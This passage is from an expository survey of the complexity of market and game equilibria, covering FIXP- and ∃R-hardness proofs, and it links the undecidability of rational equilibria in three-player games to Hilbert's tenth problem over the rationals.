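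The payment of 18 keeps the gates from interfering with one another. The output of one gate is usually an input to others and has only one budget for all of them. An input pays nothing in the reciprocal gate, but it pays 9 each time it enters Shimizu's other gate, min(1, 2 − u − v). The construction uses each variable at most twice and adds goods so that the variable's total payment is always 18.

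The gate min(1, 2 − u − v) and the constant 1 produce all the linear operations. For example, setting u = 1 gives 1 − v, and applying the gate to 1 − u and 1 − v gives min(1, u + v). Division uses a cycle, such as the equation y = max(0, u − min(1, 2y)), whose only solution is y = u/3.

### From reciprocals to squares

Reciprocals and linear operations are enough to compute squares. The simplest way to see this is the identity

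1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

Taking the reciprocal of the difference and subtracting x leaves x². A circuit cannot use this formula directly, since 1/x is greater than 1 for every x between 0 and 1. Shimizu uses a related identity and keeps every intermediate number between 0 and 1:

1. Compute r = 1/(1 + (1 + x)/2) and r′ = 1/(1 + (1 − x)/2).
2. Compute s = (3/4)(r + r′) − 1, which equals x²/(9 − x²).
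3. Compute 9(1 − 1/(1 + s)), which equals x².

For x = 0.6, the first step gives 5/9 and 5/6, the second gives 1/24, and the third gives 9(1 − 24/25) = 0.36, which is x². Three squares then give a product, because xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2. Exact throttling equilibria can therefore reproduce any algebraic circuit. Shimizu credits GPT-6 with the auction gadgets, which apply Shimizu's own idea of building circuits from reciprocals.

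### ROI pacing and sponsored shopping

ROI pacing yields a reciprocal less directly. Suppose the cap on multipliers is 4 and a bidder represents x with the multiplier 3 + x. Shimizu's nonlinear gate then uses these values:

| | Shared good | Private good | Reading good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3/2 | – |
| Partner | 2 | – | 13/4 |
| Input | – | – | 3/4 |

The partner always wins the reading good, because it bids at least 13/4 and the input bids at most 3. The partner pays the input's bid of (3/4)(3 + x), which leaves it a surplus of 1 − 3x/4. The input pays nothing for this good, so its ROI constraint does not change. The output gets its private good for free and has a surplus of 3/2.

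As in the earlier example with √5, the output and the partner use up their surpluses by overpaying for the shared good, on which they tie. If the price is p and the output's share is s, then

s(p − 1) = 3/2 and (1 − s)(p − 2) = 1 − 3x/4.

The output's multiplier is p. Writing it as 3 + y and eliminating s gives

x = 2 − 4y/3 − 1/(1 + y/2).

The gate y = G(x) involves the reciprocal of its output y, but a circuit needs the reciprocal of an input. To apply the gate backwards to a number w, Shimizu adds two variables, u and z, with u = G(z) and z equal to z + u − w, clamped to the range from 0 to 1. If z is strictly between 0 and 1, the second equation requires u = w. Because G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 0, u = w also holds when z is 0 or 1. So z = 2 − 4w/3 − 1/(1 + w/2), and a linear gate can extract the reciprocal. For w = 1/2, z is 8/15 and the reciprocal is 2 − 2/3 − 8/15 = 4/5. Similar values work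 for every fixed cap above 1. With a cap of exactly 1, every bidder bids their value and the problem is trivial.

In sponsored shopping, all the items compete in one ranking, so an item from one gate can set the price of an item from another. Shimizu prevents this by making the values in gate i around 2³⁵ⁱ, so that each gate's items form separate groups in the ranking, and a guard's item with a known bid comes last in every group. To pass on its multiplier, an input must own an item in the ranking and pay the guard's bid for it, so Shimizu adds that amount to the input's budget.

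An ROI constraint has no budget to increase, and the extra item also adds to the value that the input wins. Huang and colleagues compensate by giving the input a second item. Other bidders in the construction force the prices of the two items to add up to their combined value, so if one price rises, the other falls by the same amount and the input's ROI constraint is unaffected.

### How small the hard markets can be

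Hardness holds even for markets with few connections and simple numbers, as Huang and colleagues show.

| Market | Restrictions under which exact equilibria remain FIXP-hard |
|---|---|
| Second-price ROI pacing | at most two interested bidders per good and four goods per bidder; values from a fixed finite list that depends only on the cap |
| Second-price throttling | at most three bids per good and four goods per bidder; bids and budgets from fixed finite lists |
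| Sponsored shopping, budgets | one auction that shows all items, with equal clicks; a constant limit on items per bidder |
| Sponsored shopping, ROI | the same, but if the cap is fixed in advance, the limit on items depends on it |

For ROI pacing and throttling, the difficulty therefore comes from the number of bidders and the connections between them, not from long numbers in the input. Huang and colleagues also cite polynomial-time algorithms that find exact equilibria in sponsored shopping when the number of advertisers or the number of slots is fixed.

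### How much easier approximation is

The table compares exact equilibria with weak approximations.

| Market | Exact equilibrium | Weak approximation |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, subjective beliefs | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Sponsored shopping, budgets or ROI | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Second-price throttling | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Second-price ROI pacing | FIXP-complete | PPAD-hard |
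| Second-price budget pacing | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| First-price throttling | can be irrational | polynomial time for any fixed error |
| First-price budget pacing | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Allowing a large error does not always make an equilibrium easier to find. In sponsored shopping, the error γ relaxes only the rule that a bidder who holds back must use up its spending limit. Hansen and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed γ below 1, whether bidders have budgets or ROI constraints. At γ = 1, the rule disappears and the problem becomes trivial. For γ below 1, the problem is hard even in a single auction that shows every item and gives each the same number of clicks. Every ranking then gives a bidder the same value, so only the payments matter.

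The proof uses the rule that a bidder's own items cannot set one another's prices. If a bidder owns 100 identical items, a single rival bid just below them sets the price of all 100. Raising that bid by 1 raises the bidder's total payment by 100, which is enough to outweigh the allowed error and interference from other gates.

The problem is also in PPAD, even for exponentially small γ. Hansen and colleagues write the equilibrium conditions as a piecewise-linear circuit, except for one operation that multiplies ranking probabilities by payments. They round that product, and the relaxed spending rule allows for the error. The conditions on bids, rankings and spending limits still hold exactly.

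Second-price budget pacing needs no such rounding, because it always has an exact rational equilibrium.

Huang and colleagues prove that strong approximation, by contrast, is FIXP_a-complete in all four kinds of market they study. An efficient algorithm for it in any of these markets could therefore also decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number.

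## Can one tell whether a given game has a rational equilibrium?

Every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium. For three or more players, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a game with rational payoffs has one. This follows from OpenAI's 2026 proof that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution.

A game can have both rational and irrational equilibria, so whether it has an irrational one is a separate question. An algorithm can answer it, but the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

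### The existential theory of the reals

The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy these conditions", where the conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients. It contains the statement that some real x satisfies x² = 2, but not the statement that some real x satisfies x² = −1. The class ∃R consists of the yes-or-no questions that a computer can efficiently translate into the question of whether such a statement is true. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes ∃R as a version of NP in which the proof of a "yes" answer may consist of real numbers and the checker calculates with them exactly.

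Deciding whether a system of quadratic equations with integer coefficients has a real solution is ∃R-complete. Allowing higher powers doesn't make the problem harder, because an equation such as x⁴ = 2 can be rewritten as y = x² and y² = 2. ∃R contains NP because the equation x² = x forces x to be 0 or 1, which lets these systems encode logical formulas. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that an algorithm can decide every problem in ∃R, and Meiburg's theorem now places ∃R in the counting hierarchy.

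Schaefer and Štefankovič prove that deciding whether a system of strict inequalities has a solution is as hard as deciding whether a system of equations has a real one, even though solvable systems of strict inequalities always have rational solutions. If a polynomial g is never negative and has no zero in some bounded region, its smallest value there is larger than an explicit, extremely small number δ. So g = 0 has a solution in the region exactly when g < δ does. For example, no rational x satisfies (x² − 2)² = 0, but x = 1.41 satisfies (x² − 2)² < 1/1000. A few inequalities can describe a small enough δ by repeated squaring. Deciding whether a system has a rational solution is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether it has a real one.

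### Turning equations into a game

In a two-player game, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a second equilibrium, or an equilibrium that gives each player at least a given payoff. With three or more players, these problems are ∃R-complete. They belong to ∃R because the equilibrium conditions are polynomial, and we can add the desired property to them, such as "every probability is at most 1/2".

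Schaefer and Štefankovič gave the first hardness proof, for the question with the limit of 1/2. They start from a polynomial function that maps a ball into itself and ask whether it has a fixed point in a smaller ball. They then turn the function into a game using Etessami and Yannakakis's method, which goes through a ten-player game. Berthelsen and Hansen use a more direct method by Hansen, in which one player bets that the equations don't hold.

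The equation 8x² = 1 can be written as the system x − y = 0 and 8xy − 1 = 0. Players 2 and 3 play their first actions with probabilities x and y. Player 1 chooses one of the two equations and bets on whether its left-hand side is positive or negative.

| Player 2 | Player 3 | x − y | 8xy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | 0 | 7 |
| first | second | 1 | −1 |
| second | first | −1 | −1 |
| second | second | 0 | −1 |

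If player 1 bets on "positive", players 2 and 3 each pay player 1 the number in the table. If player 1 bets on "negative", player 1 pays that number to each of them instead. The average of each column is the expression at the top of that column.

If both expressions are zero, no bet earns anything. If player 1 also makes each of the four bets with probability 1/4, the other two players cannot gain by changing their actions, so this is an equilibrium in which everyone earns 0. If one expression is not zero, player 1 can profit by betting on its sign. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which everyone earns 0 exactly when the equations have a solution with x and y between 0 and 1. Here the solution is x = y = √2/4, or about 0.354.

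The next step gives every player the option to stay out. The payoffs below are a variant of Berthelsen and Hansen's.

| Who stays out | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | betting game | betting game | betting game |
| only 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| only 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

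Player 1 never loses on average in an equilibrium of the betting game, because betting equally on everything earns 0. Players 2 and 3 therefore never gain on average. Each of them strictly prefers to stay out unless the other two players are certain to enter and they would lose nothing on average in the betting game. If players 2 and 3 stay out, player 1 does too, to avoid losing 2.

This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. Either everyone stays out, or everyone enters and the equations hold. The game has a second equilibrium exactly when the equations have a solution.

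The same game also works for the question about probabilities of at most 1/2, because staying out for certain means playing an action with probability 1. In the example, players 2 and 3 play their second action with probability 0.646, but if they have an identical copy of that action, they can play each copy with probability 0.323. For larger systems, players 2 and 3 have one action for each variable, and the translation first rescales the variables so that a solution, if there is one, fits these limits.

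Overlooking irrational equilibria has led to an error about strong equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm proved that a computer can efficiently check whether a given rational strategy profile is a strong equilibrium, and concluded that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that this does not follow, because the only strong equilibria may be irrational, and even a rational one may need fractions with exponentially many digits. They prove that deciding existence is ∃R-complete.

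### Deciding whether an irrational equilibrium exists

In the example, everyone staying out is a rational equilibrium, and every equilibrium in which the players enter is irrational because x is √2/4. The same idea works for any system of equations, because adding a new variable z and the equation 8z² = 1 makes every solution contain an irrational number. The resulting game has an irrational equilibrium exactly when the original system has a real solution. Berthelsen and Hansen use this method to prove that deciding whether an irrational equilibrium exists is ∃R-hard, even for three-player zero-sum games. It is therefore at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which Bilò and Mavronicolas had asked about.

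Berthelsen and Hansen did not know whether any algorithm could decide if a game has an irrational equilibrium, but a short argument shows that one can. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial, so an algorithm can decide whether a game has infinitely many equilibria. If it does, the equilibria include a curve, which contains uncountably many points. Only countably many points have all rational coordinates, so some equilibrium is irrational. If there are finitely many equilibria, the algorithm can compute an exact representation of each probability and check whether it is rational.

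### Deciding whether a rational equilibrium exists

For the question about rational equilibria, the equilibrium in which everyone stays out must be irrational so that it doesn't count. Berthelsen and Hansen therefore split the option to stay out into two versions. If all three players stay out, they play the zero-sum game whose only equilibrium involves √6, with its payoffs divided by six and their choices of version as their moves. Player 1 loses at most 1 this way, which is still better than losing 2 by entering, and players 2 and 3 also still prefer to stay out. The rest of the argument doesn't change.

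The new game, whose equation is 8x² = 1, has no rational equilibrium. If we replace the 7 in the betting table with 8, the equation becomes 9x² = 1, and the game has a rational equilibrium in which everyone enters and x = y = 1/3. In general, the game for cx² = 1, where c is a positive whole number, has a rational equilibrium exactly when c is a perfect square.

Berthelsen and Hansen's theorem assumes that if the equations have a rational solution, they have one within distance 1 of the origin. Their reduction needs this assumption because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Any system over the reals can be rescaled to satisfy the assumption, using known bounds on the size of real solutions, but Berthelsen and Hansen knew no such bound for rational solutions.

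An extra equation removes the restriction. Write the unknowns as fractions u₁/s, u₂/s, … with a common denominator, and multiply the equations by s². Multiplying all the u's and s by the same small fraction does not change the solution, so we can make them as small as we like. We then only need to exclude s = 0, which the following equation does:

y₁² + y₂² + y₃² = 7 + sz, with z between −1 and 1.

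If s were 0, then 7 would be a sum of three rational squares. Clearing denominators would give a² + b² + c² = 7d² in whole numbers, and we could divide this equation by 4 until a, b, c and d were not all even. Whole-number squares leave remainders of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8. If d is odd, the right-hand side leaves a remainder of 7, which three squares cannot add up to. If d is even, a, b and c must all be even, a contradiction. If s is not 0, we can choose fractions y₁, y₂ and y₃ whose squares add up to within |s| of 7, and z makes up the difference. All the unknowns are now bounded, so a final rescaling satisfies the assumption.

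Deciding whether a three-player game has a rational equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a rational solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists this hardness result along with the open question of whether any algorithm can solve the game problem.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

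In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines, in finitely many steps, whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Koymans and Pagano (2026), in *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, quote the original wording. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such procedure exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

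Tarski's algorithm solves the same problem for real solutions, where a change of sign shows that a solution exists. For example, 8x² − 1 is −1 at 0 and 7 at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between, but the change of sign does not show whether that zero is a fraction.

Matiyasevich's theorem does not directly settle the rational case. One way to use it would be to find polynomial equations with rational unknowns that have a solution exactly when t is an integer. An algorithm for rational solutions would then also decide whether equations have integer solutions, which the theorem rules out. In 2016, Jochen Koenigsmann found such equations for the opposite condition, that t is not an integer. *ℚ∖ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 7 unknowns*, which reduces the number of unknowns in equations of this kind, still described the rational case as open in July 2026.

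By 7 October 2026, *OpenAI Math* listed a proof that no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations have rational solutions. *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux, 2026) traces the proof's main strategy to Thanases Pheidas and gives a shorter version of it.

1. Take the curve y² = x³ − (3 − √2)²x, whose points can be added to one another by a rational formula. A suitable set of its points consists exactly of the multiples nP of one point P, where n is any integer. Choosing a point from this set is therefore a way to choose an integer using only rational unknowns, because each coordinate a + b√2 consists of two of them.
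2. To use n in other equations, we need a rational number t that equals it. Polynomial conditions can force t − n to be divisible by each of a long list of primes.
3. If t and n were different, t − n would have to be enormous to be divisible by so many primes. Bounds on the sizes of t and n rule this out, with finitely many exceptions that further conditions can exclude.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues assume three unproved conjectures, including the *abc* conjecture, to keep their version short. OpenAI's proof uses theorems instead of these conjectures, and two of the theorems come from companion papers.

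Sun's *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (2026) notes that OpenAI's construction gives no limit on the number of unknowns and proves that 38 are enough for undecidability. OpenAI's paper also doesn't define the integers by a single polynomial condition, but according to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, two AI-generated preprints proposed such a definition on 5 November. *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) describes the negative answer for the rationals as established "in a strong form" and then considers larger sets of numbers.

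### What undecidability means for games

Together with the reduction above, OpenAI's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a three-player game has a rational equilibrium, even if the game is zero-sum. If a rational equilibrium exists, a program can find one by listing all the strategy profiles with rational probabilities, starting with the shortest, and checking each in turn. But if none exists, the program runs forever, and no general method can determine when to stop it.

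In particular, no computable function of the payoff table limits how long the fractions in the shortest rational equilibrium can be. If one did, the program could stop searching once it reached that limit. Cramer's rule gives such a limit for two-player games. Even short equations can require long fractions. For example, a² + b² = c² and ab = 314 describe a right triangle with area 157. In the simplest rational solution, found by Don Zagier, one side has a 25-digit numerator and a 24-digit denominator.

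An algorithm can still answer the question for every game with finitely many equilibria, such as the √13 game, by computing them all and checking whether any is rational. The undecidability must therefore come from games with infinitely many equilibria. All of these games have irrational equilibria, but they may or may not have a rational one.

### Win-lose games and Boolean games

According to the 2024 catalogue, deciding whether an irrational equilibrium exists is ∃R-hard even for three-player win-lose games.

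Bilò and Mavronicolas translate a logical formula into a three-player win-lose game that contains a smaller game with a single, irrational equilibrium. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the whole game has only that irrational equilibrium. Otherwise, it has exactly one rational equilibrium for each satisfying assignment. Counting the rational equilibria is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Bilò and Mavronicolas state that deciding whether a rational equilibrium exists is NP-complete, but their proof shows only that it is NP-hard. The problem may not belong to NP, because the obvious proof of a "yes" answer, the equilibrium itself, may be too long.

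In a Boolean game, each player sets some true-or-false variables and wins if their own logical formula is true. Ianovski proves that deciding whether such a game has a rational equilibrium is NEXP-hard, where NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A player with 20 variables has about a million actions, so a short set of formulas can describe a game with an enormous payoff table.

Ianovski's players can either play a two-player Boolean game or use gadgets with irrational equilibria, and a rational equilibrium exists exactly when the two-player game has an equilibrium that gives player 1 a required payoff. Because actions are set by true-or-false variables, each player's number of actions must be a power of two. A player in the irrational gadget has three actions, so Ianovski adds a fourth that never wins. That player can always earn more than zero with another action, so no equilibrium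 uses the fourth.
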